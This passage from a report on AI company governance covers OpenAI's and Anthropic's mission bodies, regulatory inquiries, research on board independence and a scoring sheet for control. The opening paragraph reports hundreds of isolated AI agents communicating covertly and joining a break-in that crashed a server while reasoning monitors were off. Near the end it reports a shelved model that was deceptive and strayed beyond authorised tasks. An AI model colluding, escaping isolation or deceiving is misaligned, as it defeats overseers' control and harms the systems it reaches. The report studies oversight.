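The events before the July 2026 break-in are the hardest test so far of the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

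Not For Private Gain considers the break-in foreseeable and avoidable, and the dates support this. But a bad safety decision isn't necessarily made for profit. Also, the rule binds directors, and the people who made these decisions seem to have been employees. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, which would be the most useful fact to know. It has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

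The report card's harshest heading on safety, that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission", refers to the wording of a mission statement. Under the memorandum, the mission that must stay the same is the one in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, so a new mission statement is not a breach unless the certificate changed too. The new wording might still be a sign of changing priorities.

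#### Independent directors

The condition on independence may be the easiest to satisfy on paper, because the commercial board decides whether its own members are independent. Altman doesn't count as independent because he is an employee. Five others have some tie to OpenAI's business: D'Angelo, Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and the two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince. If all these ties were disqualifying, only three of the nine directors would be independent.

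That would be a strict test, since the chief executive of a bank that buys software from OpenAI has little reason to favour the company. Adding only the two bankers to the independent directors would bring their number to five, the minimum for a majority. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the names of the directors it considers independent and its reasons, as Not For Private Gain has requested.

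### Allegations and open inquiries

Altman's investments drew congressional attention during the trial. On 8 May James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked OpenAI for a briefing and documents about conflicts of interest by 22 May. He asked about an audit committee that the board had created after Altman's return to review such conflicts. The letter, which was not a subpoena, was part of a wider inquiry into non-profit money invested in start-ups.

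Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely. Their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to Columbia Gorge News. They were worried partly about state pension funds that might buy the shares. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government's request for comment (*State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*), and the SEC declined to comment to Reuters.

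OpenAI's preliminary paperwork for a listing became public knowledge in June (AP, 2026). EyesOnOpenAI then wrote to the SEC too. Bracy and Aguilar, two of its members, argue that the SEC should pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. They warn that the SEC has instead proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition sent a separate letter asking Bonta for an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets and a review of whether the memorandum provides enough independent oversight.

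Republican officials, a labour-backed coalition and Musk all make similar accusations, but they rely heavily on the same trial evidence and newspaper investigations. Comer's letter cites only news reports for its claims about Altman's investments. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence that anyone broke a rule, though it shows that people with different politics find the facts troubling.

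A second group of inquiries followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena that month. The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and its board members, so it could produce records of what the safety committee knew. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

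California's inquiry is the most relevant to control. Bonta's office confirmed, in reply to a public records request from EyesOnOpenAI, that it was investigating OpenAI. In September it also announced an investigation into the break-in. An open investigation means that officials have questions, and many end without action.

### What the regulators can enforce

California can sue over the memorandum in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no fines. A court would most likely order OpenAI to do what it had promised, such as appointing a missing director. Bonta also keeps his ordinary powers over charities that operate in California. The verdict against Musk concerned his own delay in suing, not the state's.

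Under the memorandum, Bonta's agreement not to oppose the conversion depends on OpenAI having given him all the material facts. EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to find out whether the company withheld information about Cerebras. OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, according to the report card. If the two companies were already negotiating in October 2025 and OpenAI left out a conflict that mattered to his review, Bonta could argue that his consent no longer holds. No public evidence shows that this happened, and undoing the conversion after investors had relied on it would be extremely difficult.

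The SEC has more immediate leverage because OpenAI needs its clearance to sell shares to the public. It can ask for fuller disclosure and delay an offering until OpenAI provides it, which could finally reveal who approved the Cerebras and Sierra deals. But the SEC's job is to make sure investors know about conflicts of interest, so a company that discloses them accurately can usually keep them.

Other states can investigate possible harm to their residents, and a congressional committee can demand evidence and propose laws, but neither can enforce California's memorandum. None of these authorities can dismiss a chief executive or halt a model merely because they disagree with the Foundation's directors. Judges and regulators can protect the Foundation's right to control OpenAI, but the directors still have to be willing to exercise that right.

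## Statistical and comparative studies of boards in other organisations

Economists have studied thousands of boards outside the AI industry, mostly to learn whether directors challenge the managers they supervise. The number of independent directors, which stock exchanges and OpenAI's settlement with California both rely on, predicts little. When directors joined and who had a say in choosing them seem to be better predictors. But few studies measure whether an organisation kept to its mission, and those that do rarely track changes in its board.

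### Counting independent directors

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, compared 934 of the largest American companies from 1985 to 1995. They scored each board by subtracting the percentage of insiders from the percentage of independent directors, so a board with 70% independent directors and 20% insiders scored 50. Companies with higher scores performed no better than the rest. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no sign that this helped.

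If troubled companies add independent directors, a simple comparison will make independent boards look worse than they are. The study also used board membership data from only early 1991 and, for 205 of the companies, early 1988, so it missed most changes during the decade.

*Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found a different result in later data, from 1998 to 2007, using statistical methods meant to separate cause from effect. Companies with more independent boards had worse operating results before 2002 and better ones afterwards, when a new federal law and new stock exchange rules had tightened oversight. There was no significant relationship for 2000 to 2005 as a whole. Because the relationship changed sign within ten years, board independence is a poor guide to any single board in 2026.

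Bhagat and Bolton found that companies with more independent boards performed better when outsiders could easily get information about them, and that companies with heavy research spending benefited from having fewer independent directors. Independent directors may therefore help AI developers less, because these companies spend heavily on research and outsiders struggle to judge their models.

Counting independent directors also gives each one equal weight. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2014) found that between 1998 and 2009, companies where most independent directors were powerful had about 6.6% higher market value relative to assets than other companies. Shareholders may like such directors for reasons unrelated to any mission, but the result suggests that a former head of the Federal Reserve and a little-known academic shouldn't count the same.

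### Directors who joined after the chief executive

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) proposed measuring co-option, the share of a board's members appointed after the current chief executive took office, regardless of whether those members are formally independent. Chief executives usually have some influence over appointments, so directors appointed during their tenure may feel more loyal to them.

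Suppose a new chief executive inherits a board of ten, seven of them independent. Over the next six years, four of the seven retire and four new independent directors replace them. The board is 70% independent throughout, but co-option has risen from zero to 40%. The share of directors who are independent and also predate the chief executive has fallen from 70% to 30%. (This leaves aside the chief executive's own seat.)

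The study covered American listed companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010. The average board was 69% independent and 47% co-opted, and the two measures were almost unrelated. The main regressions compared each company with itself over time and controlled for board independence and the chief executive's years in office. The table shows the results when co-option was one standard deviation above average, at 79% instead of 47%.

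| Outcome | Difference at 79% co-option | Result of the 2002 test described below |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after poor share returns | The link was almost two thirds weaker | Same direction, weak evidence |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Same direction, strong evidence |
| Chief executive's gain when the share price rises | 12% lower, not statistically significant | No clear effect |
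| Capital spending | 3% higher | No clear effect |

The percentage of independent directors had no significant effect on whether boards dismissed chief executives for poor returns, and boards with more independent directors did not pay chief executives less. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office were associated with lower chief executive pay and with dismissals that followed performance more closely. On this evidence, co-option, the appointment of directors after the chief executive takes office, predicts weak oversight better than the percentage of independent directors does.

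Showing that co-option causes weak oversight is harder, because a powerful chief executive might get both a friendly board and high pay. Coles and colleagues therefore used a 2002 rule change by the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors. These directors had all joined after the chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen oversight also increased co-option. Only the result on pay held up well in this test. The estimate for dismissals was more than four times the original but barely statistically significant, which suggests it is imprecise.

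The study also had to infer which departures were dismissals, and it counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60, including any who left for a better job. In the main regression, dismissals were more common at higher levels of co-option but depended less on the share price. A mission body is more likely to dismiss someone for hiding a safety problem than for poor returns, and the study has no data on dismissals for that kind of reason.

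The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes findings for and against co-option. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-option to defences against hostile bids and to higher pay, and argue that it leads to poor financial performance. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails.

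Both findings could be true, because a friendly board protects a chief executive's good and bad decisions. At an AI company, such a board might help a cautious chief executive resist investors, or an ambitious one resist the mission body. More innovation isn't necessarily reassuring if the worry is that the company is moving too fast.

The measure works poorly for founders who have run the company since it began. Nearly every other director joined later, so co-option starts near 100% and can't rise much. The measure is also valid only if the chief executive influenced the appointments. A director chosen by Anthropic's trust over the chief executive's objections would count as co-opted, even though the appointment would be good evidence of the trust's independence.

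### How investors take over start-up boards

Studies of listed companies reveal little about how investors first gain control. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) followed 7,780 venture-backed American start-ups from 2002 to 2017. They combined official filings with commercial databases and classified each director as an executive, an investor or independent.

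Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first funding round. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62%. In between, neither side had a majority at many companies, and independent directors could break ties. A typical board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

It is therefore normal for investors to gain control of a start-up's board. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual because their investors did not, even though both companies raised far more money than an ordinary start-up.

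Founders' shrinking ownership explains only part of the change in board control at ordinary start-ups. The need for money also matters, and Ewens and Malenko tested this using the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service in 2006. Start-ups in some industries no longer had to buy expensive servers, and their boards became less likely to fall under investor control than those in other industries. Founders also keep more control when investors compete to fund them. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of boards at companies first funded in 2003, but only about 25% at those first funded in 2013.

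The type of independent director also changes. Those who join late have typically held several executive jobs and served on the boards of listed companies, and they are especially likely to join as a company prepares to list. This supports the innocent explanation for Chris Liddell's appointment at Anthropic and for the two bankers on OpenAI's commercial board.

The sample isn't fully representative. Many start-ups never file the form that Ewens and Malenko relied on, and those in the sample were more likely to be based outside California and to go public. The data show who held board seats but not how directors voted.

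Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) studied board control in the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. Investors had a board majority in 25% of cases, founders in 14% and neither side in 61%. The sample was not random, since the researchers used firms they already knew, and it was missing 41% of the companies' funding rounds.

About 18% of the contracts would give investors more power on the board if something went wrong, nearly always a missed dividend or a failure to buy back the investors' shares when they were entitled to demand it. Only one contract in the sample tied board rights to a financial target, so Hart's example of investors taking over a board when earnings fall too low is possible but rare. Financial targets affected shareholder votes somewhat more often.

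Investors usually lost rights when a company succeeded. In 95% of the funding rounds, their special shares would automatically become ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid. It was therefore standard for Anthropic's investors to lose their reserved board seat when the company listed, but unusual for the founders to gain most of the votes for that seat.

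Investors also ask for more control when they expect trouble. Kaplan and Strömberg (2002), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, examined 67 investments by 11 firms and found that investors had more control rights in riskier ventures. If a company whose investors have strong control rights later behaves badly, the cause may be the risks that led them to demand control, rather than the control itself.

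### Mission drift in microfinance and hospitals

Microfinance institutions make very small loans to poor people, and many began as charities. They are useful for comparison because average loan size is a rough measure of whether they are keeping to their mission. If it grows, the lender may be moving towards richer customers. Debate about this shift became heated after the Mexican lender Banco Compartamos went public and a few people made $450 million.

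In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used rating agency reports on 379 institutions in 74 countries, covering 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Loans tended to be larger where profit or cost per customer was higher. Seeking more profit could therefore cause drift, but an institution could offset this by becoming more efficient.

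That study's model excluded governance by design, so its results don't show that boards prevented drift. The sample included only institutions that had agreed to be rated, usually to attract funding. Loan size is also an imperfect measure of drift, since a successful borrower may need a larger loan the next time.

Mersland and Strøm (2008), in *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions*, compared 278 institutions in 60 countries and found that most features of governance had little effect on finances or service to the poor. Non-profits and shareholder-owned companies did equally well on both. Institutions whose chief executive also chaired the board served more borrowers, which counts against the usual advice to separate the two jobs.

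However, most institutions reported their board's membership only once, and the study assumed that it stayed the same for up to four years. The study could therefore compare different boards but not measure the effect of changing a board, which is the effect relevant to drift. Its finding of no effect is weak evidence that changes in a board don't matter.

Hospitals offer a clearer test because many American non-profit hospitals have become for-profit companies, often with a charitable foundation receiving the proceeds. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that in the first two years after a conversion, profits rose sharply, staffing fell and more patients died. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline.

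Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*. They compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals improved their profit margins by 1.8 percentage points more than the others, but their death rates did not get worse and they did not treat a smaller share of poor or minority patients.

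Neither study could assign conversions at random, and a hospital in financial trouble may convert because it is already changing. The newer study is larger and more relevant to modern hospitals, so losing non-profit control doesn't always harm the people an organisation serves. But Picone and colleagues expected converted hospitals to cut the kinds of quality that patients can't easily see, and much of an AI company's safety work is at least as hard for outsiders to see. The comparison with hospitals fits OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 better than the final settlement.

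### Danish companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundations rarely gave up ownership, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer.

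These results suggest that control by a foundation can last for generations without ruining the business. But replacing managers less often could reflect either patience or weak oversight. Founders also tend to create foundations at companies that are already successful, so a company's survival may not be entirely due to its foundation.

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each foundation's board was from its company's managers. Companies with more separation performed better financially. This is the best statistical evidence against the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. It is reasonable to guess that separation also protects a mission, but the study did not test this.

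A Danish foundation also generally needs permission from the authorities to change the main terms of its charter. OpenAI has a weaker requirement, to notify California's attorney general before the Foundation gives up important powers, and Anthropic's founders and employees can reportedly overrule its trust by themselves. Most large Danish foundation-owned companies can also pay for their investments from profits, so they rarely have to raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors.

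### Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk

Two recent disputes show how much a mission body's influence depends on the powers its members hold. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the ice cream maker's social mission and brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and the right to appoint the chief executive.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Its parent company, Unilever, responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, which continued to sell there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides later settled. Another lawsuit accused Unilever of silencing the company's political statements and, in 2025, of removing its chief executive without proper consultation. Unilever then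 spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which made the independent board's chair ineligible to stay.

The directors Fried warned about caused Unilever a lot of trouble, but they couldn't keep their most important decision in force because Unilever owned the business that the decision concerned.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had far more power. Through its holding company, it owned about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but held about 77% of the votes. By 2025 the company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half in little over a year. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board, but the board preferred a more gradual change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced they would leave. In November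 shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair as well.

The foundation's decision remained in force, unlike the one OpenAI's non-profit made in 2023. But the foundation acted mainly because the company was doing badly in the market. A foundation can be a demanding commercial owner, particularly when most of its wealth is in one company, as is also true of the OpenAI Foundation. After the change, one person chaired both boards, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI, which reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good performance.

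At Novo Nordisk, an indicator that counted independent directors would have shown a serious loss, while one that tracked the mission body's power would have shown that power growing, or at least being used. Neither would have shown whether the company would make better medicines or treat patients more fairly under the new board.

### Applying the findings to AI companies

Direct evidence from AI companies will remain scarce for a long time. In the sample used by Coles and colleagues, about 2.5% of chief executives were dismissed each year. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together dismiss one chief executive about every 20 years, which is too few to test whether co-option protects a chief executive. Averages from other industries can suggest which facts to look for, but they can't show what is happening at either company.

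One finding seems most likely to carry over to AI companies: a director's formal independence is a weak indicator without the history of the appointment, because directors in any industry can be loyal to whoever helped choose them. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because the S&P 1500 contains few companies with a mission body and the study measured reactions to share prices.

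The link between money and control probably carries over to AI companies too. Their enormous need for capital should favour investors, but investors have been so eager to buy stakes that founders and mission bodies have been able to keep control. If Ewens and Malenko are right about bargaining power, a mission body is most at risk of losing control when the company still needs tens of billions of dollars and investors have lost their enthusiasm. A company that has kept investors off its board during a boom may not be able to do so then.

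The biggest gap in the comparison is that none of these studies measures whether employees could leave together for a competitor. Novo Nordisk would have kept its patents and factories if some of its scientists had resigned in protest, whereas much of OpenAI's value in 2023 could have moved to Microsoft within weeks. Co-option may help predict whether directors are willing to challenge a chief executive, but OpenAI's directors lost despite being willing to do so.

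## Comparing AI companies with a common set of indicators

Several organisations grade AI companies on governance, but they focus more on published policies than on who sits on the board and how those members were appointed. Scoring companies on the same facts about control makes them easier to compare, but the total score can be misleading. For example, the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and backed down within days has the highest total on the seven indicators tried here.

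### How existing ratings score governance

The newest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The fourth assesses whether a company's legal form, ownership and directors' duties allow it to put safety ahead of short-term profit.

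Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the reviewers' grades. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves an A (4 points) for structure and a C (2 points) for whistleblowing. If structure counts for a quarter of the grade, the result is 2.5 points, between a C+ and a B-. If it counts for half, the result is 3 points, a B. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much structure mattered.

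The institute gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. It also rated whistleblowing policies out of ten, and the top three companies scored almost the same: 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. Their different governance grades therefore probably reflect their structures and their past treatment of whistleblowers.

One of the whistleblowing scores covers whether staff have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. OpenAI and Google scored ten and Anthropic scored zero. This score bears directly on control because directors who depend on managers for information need such a channel. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever sent his complaints about Altman to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email.

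The index's evidence on structure is thin and partly out of date. It extends to 3 June 2026, but the entry on Anthropic is unchanged from a year earlier. The entry describes a trust with five members, although only three were in office. It also describes a board majority for the trust's appointees as still to come, although they had already held one that spring. The entry on OpenAI covers the Foundation's control and stake but not the overlap between the two boards. Google DeepMind and Meta each get a single line identifying them as for-profit companies.

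The grades are also a poor guide to changes in control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic an A- for governance and OpenAI a C-. Anthropic's grade then fell although its entry on structure did not change, and OpenAI's rose in the year its non-profit gave up direct management of the business.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, looked more closely at oversight in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. OpenAI scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and Anthropic scored 25%. For having another oversight body outside the board, OpenAI scored 0% and Anthropic scored 75% because of its trust.

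A grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) combines these two criteria into totals of 50% for Anthropic and 45% for OpenAI. The totals are nearly equal even though the two companies' designs are almost opposites. OpenAI's score depends on which body its Safety and Security Committee belongs to. The committee belonged to OpenAI's only board when the company wrote its policy, but it now belongs to the Foundation, outside the commercial board. If the committee counted under both criteria, OpenAI's total would double to 90% without any change in the committee's powers.

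Investors also rate governance, for their own purposes. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) gave the company a score of 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook didn't yet know whether the founders would get control or whether the trust would keep its status. An investor may lower a company's score for founder control or for a powerful trust, but only founder control is a possible threat to the mission.

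### A coding sheet with seven items

The coding sheet below is an illustration created for this report, not an established measure. Each item is scored out of 100, with higher scores meaning more protection for the mission.

| Item | What to count | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seats | Company directors in office whom the mission body chose | The percentage |
| 2. Financial ties | Company directors who don't work for the company or an investor in it, own part of it, or have a stake in or run a business that gains from its growth | The percentage |
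| 3. Overlap | Members of the mission body who also sit on the company's board | 100 minus the percentage |
| 4. Co-option | Directors, other than the chief executive, who joined after the chief executive took office | 100 minus the percentage |
| 5. Abolition | Whether anyone can abolish the mission body without its consent | 100 if nobody can, otherwise 0 |
| 6. Powers | The mission body's rights to get information and to halt a release | 50 for each |
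| 7. Use | Public evidence that the mission body has overruled or delayed management | 100 if there is any, otherwise 0 |

For the second item, being an ordinary customer of the company doesn't count as a tie. Nor do directors' fees, even if the company pays them in shares.

#### OpenAI

| Item | 17 November 2023 | March 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seats | 6 of 6 = 100% | 7 of 7 = 100% | 9 of 9 = 100% |
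| 2. No financial ties | 3 of 6 = 50% | 6 of 7 = 86% | 5 of 9 = 56% |
| 3. Overlap | Only one board | Only one board | 9 of 11 = 82% |
| 4. Co-option | 1 of 5 = 20% | 5 of 6 = 83% | 7 of 8 = 88% |
| 5. Who can abolish it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 6. Powers | Information and halting | Information and halting | Information and halting |
| 7. Use | Dismissed Altman, then reversed | None by the new board | Two formal requests for delay |

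The biggest change is in co-option. In November 2023, Helen Toner was the only director who had joined since Altman became chief executive in 2019. Four months later, every director except Adam D'Angelo had joined since then. Meanwhile, the share of directors without financial ties rose from 50% to 86%, so anyone looking only at financial independence would have seen a clear improvement. The high co-option figure doesn't mean Altman picked everyone, since Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined through a settlement that the departing directors had accepted.

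The share without ties fell again by 2026, when D'Angelo, Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi had ties as well as Altman.

The first item stays at 100% throughout, which is misleading. No item measures how many decisions the mission body controls, so the sheet misses most of the drift that the 2025 conversion caused.

#### Anthropic

The last column uses the directors and trustees known in October 2026, since there is no clear public account of later appointments.

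| Item | September 2023 | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seats | 0 of 4 = 0% | 1 of 4 = 25% | 3 of 6 = 50% |
| 2. No financial ties | 1 of 4 = 25% | 1 of 4 = 25% | 3 of 6 = 50% |
| 3. Overlap | 0 of 5 = 0% | 0 of 3 = 0% | 0 of 4 = 0% |
| 4. Co-option | 2 of 3 = 67% | 2 of 3 = 67% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| 5. Who can abolish it | A supermajority of stockholders | A supermajority of stockholders | Reportedly, the founders and employees together |
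| 6. Powers | Information | Information | Information, and approval in one situation |
| 7. Use | None known | None known | None known |

The trust's share of seats would be 57% (four of seven) if it had filled the vacancy. The trust scores the same on this item whoever it appoints, and no item on the sheet measures character. Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

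The share of co-opted directors is a poor indicator here, because the trust itself chose three of the four co-opted directors. If those three weren't counted as co-opted, the share would be 20% instead of 80%.

The fifth item scores zero on all three dates, so the total doesn't show that the power to abolish the trust moved from investors to insiders. The entry for 2026 relies on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because doing so takes substantial agreement from several parties. Both accounts could be right, since founders and thousands of employees may rarely agree on something so drastic.

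The April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a new power of approval. According to the Future of Life Institute, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the company decides to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the risk that competitors already pose. The institute found it unclear whether the trust has a veto over other decisions. The coding gives no points for halting, because the approval power covers only one kind of argument and comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter.

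### How one director changes the result

Five of OpenAI's nine directors have no financial ties, including Robin Vince, whose bank uses OpenAI's products. If his bank's use of them counted as a tie, the number without ties would fall to four of nine (44%), no longer a majority. If D'Angelo's stake in the chip supplier Cerebras turned out to be trivial, the number would instead rise to six of nine (67%).

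The overlap figure is just as sensitive. The sheet doesn't count Paul Christiano as an overlapping director because he attends the commercial board without a vote. Counting him would raise the overlap from 82% to 91%, which would look worse even though his attendance probably helps the Foundation by giving it another source of information.

### Why a single total would mislead

Giving each item equal weight produces the following totals for December 2026, in the order of the items:

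OpenAI: (100 + 56 + 18 + 12 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 7 = 69

Anthropic: (50 + 50 + 100 + 20 + 0 + 50 + 0) ÷ 7 = 39

The same method, leaving out overlap when there was only one board, gives OpenAI 88 in November 2023 and 67 in March 2024. Anthropic gets 30 in 2023 and 33 in early 2025.

OpenAI's board has the highest total, 88, but it could not keep its most important decision in force. None of the items measures whether staff would follow the chief executive to another company. Anthropic's total rose between 2025 and 2026, even though its founders gained a majority of the general votes during that time.

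OpenAI's total is also well above Anthropic's, although the Future of Life Institute's governance grades put Anthropic ahead. Splitting the items into two groups helps to explain the difference. Four items (seats, abolition, powers and use) cover what the mission body can do and has done, and OpenAI averages 100 on these while Anthropic averages 25. The other three cover how independent the people are, and on these OpenAI averages 29 and Anthropic 57. The OpenAI Foundation has strong powers, but most of its directors also run the company it supervises. Anthropic's trust has weaker powers but is more separate from management. The overall averages of 69 and 39 don't show these differences, and a reader could reverse the ranking by giving more weight to independence.

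### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Most of the indicators don't apply to a company that has no body charged with protecting its mission. Leaving them blank would be more accurate than scoring them zero, because the company never had such a body to drift away from. Three of OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors illustrate alternative governance structures.

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control the most powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Its refusal to give up control may have mattered more than any appointment to DeepMind's leadership, but such a decision does not appear in a list of directors or a charter. The Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear which body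 inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did have a legal commitment to the public, but only briefly. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, grouped it with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures reflected concerns about AI safety. xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. It went on describing itself as a benefit corporation in court, most recently in May 2025, in its case against OpenAI. The change became widely known only in August 2025.

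The Future of Life Institute had given xAI a C- for governance a month before that, the same grade as OpenAI. A rating based on public information can therefore take more than a year to reflect a change. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the business SpaceXAI. No trust or foundation could block either change, so the owners were free to end the benefit status when they chose.

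Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company through shares with ten votes each. Someone who owned 14% of a company in such shares would have 62% of the votes if all the other shares had one vote each (140 out of 226). Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share classes with Zuckerberg's, but Zuckerberg can elect every Meta director, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect only three of seven.

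Meta also shows that conduct can improve without a change in control. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index after publishing a fuller safety policy, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its AI leadership changed. Zuckerberg kept the same control throughout, and he could use it to reverse the improvement just as easily.

### Did control predict conduct?

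Two decisions in 2026 were the opposite of what the indicators would predict. If the indicators were good predictors, a company would become more cautious as its mission body gained seats, and less cautious as the mission body came to overlap with the company's own board.

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Under the new policy, whether it would consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors are doing. The trust's influence was growing at the time, and its appointees had become a majority of the board by mid-May.

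Under the earlier policy, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the board approved revisions and the company consulted the trust, so the trustees probably knew about the change in advance. There is no known public record of what they advised. They may have supported the change, opposed it without success, or paid it little attention.

By April at the latest, the revised policy also gave the trust the power to approve certain risk reports. The company's promise weakened at about the same time as the trust's role in some decisions grew. Measuring drift by conduct and measuring it by control would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

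Some of the institute's reviewers saw the change as a serious retreat that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as taking this position, since Anthropic supports slowing down only if the whole industry does.

Comparing Anthropic with other companies is more informative than looking at its decision alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), covering the index, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a foundation, Google DeepMind belongs to a larger corporation and Meta has a controlling founder. Such different arrangements are unlikely to have produced the same retreat independently, so competition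 is probably the better explanation. Even so, the trust and the foundation either failed to prevent the retreat or didn't want to prevent it.

#### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

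The company made this commercially costly decision even though nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the commercial board. Based on the indicators for overlap and co-option, it would have seemed unlikely to do so.

The Foundation's committee could have ordered the delay, but the public explanation came from the company's safety chief, and no known report credits the committee. Zico Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay can't refer to this model, because he gave it in May. Managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to object, in which case its veto influenced the decision without being used. They also had other reasons to be careful, since California and several other states were asking questions about the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

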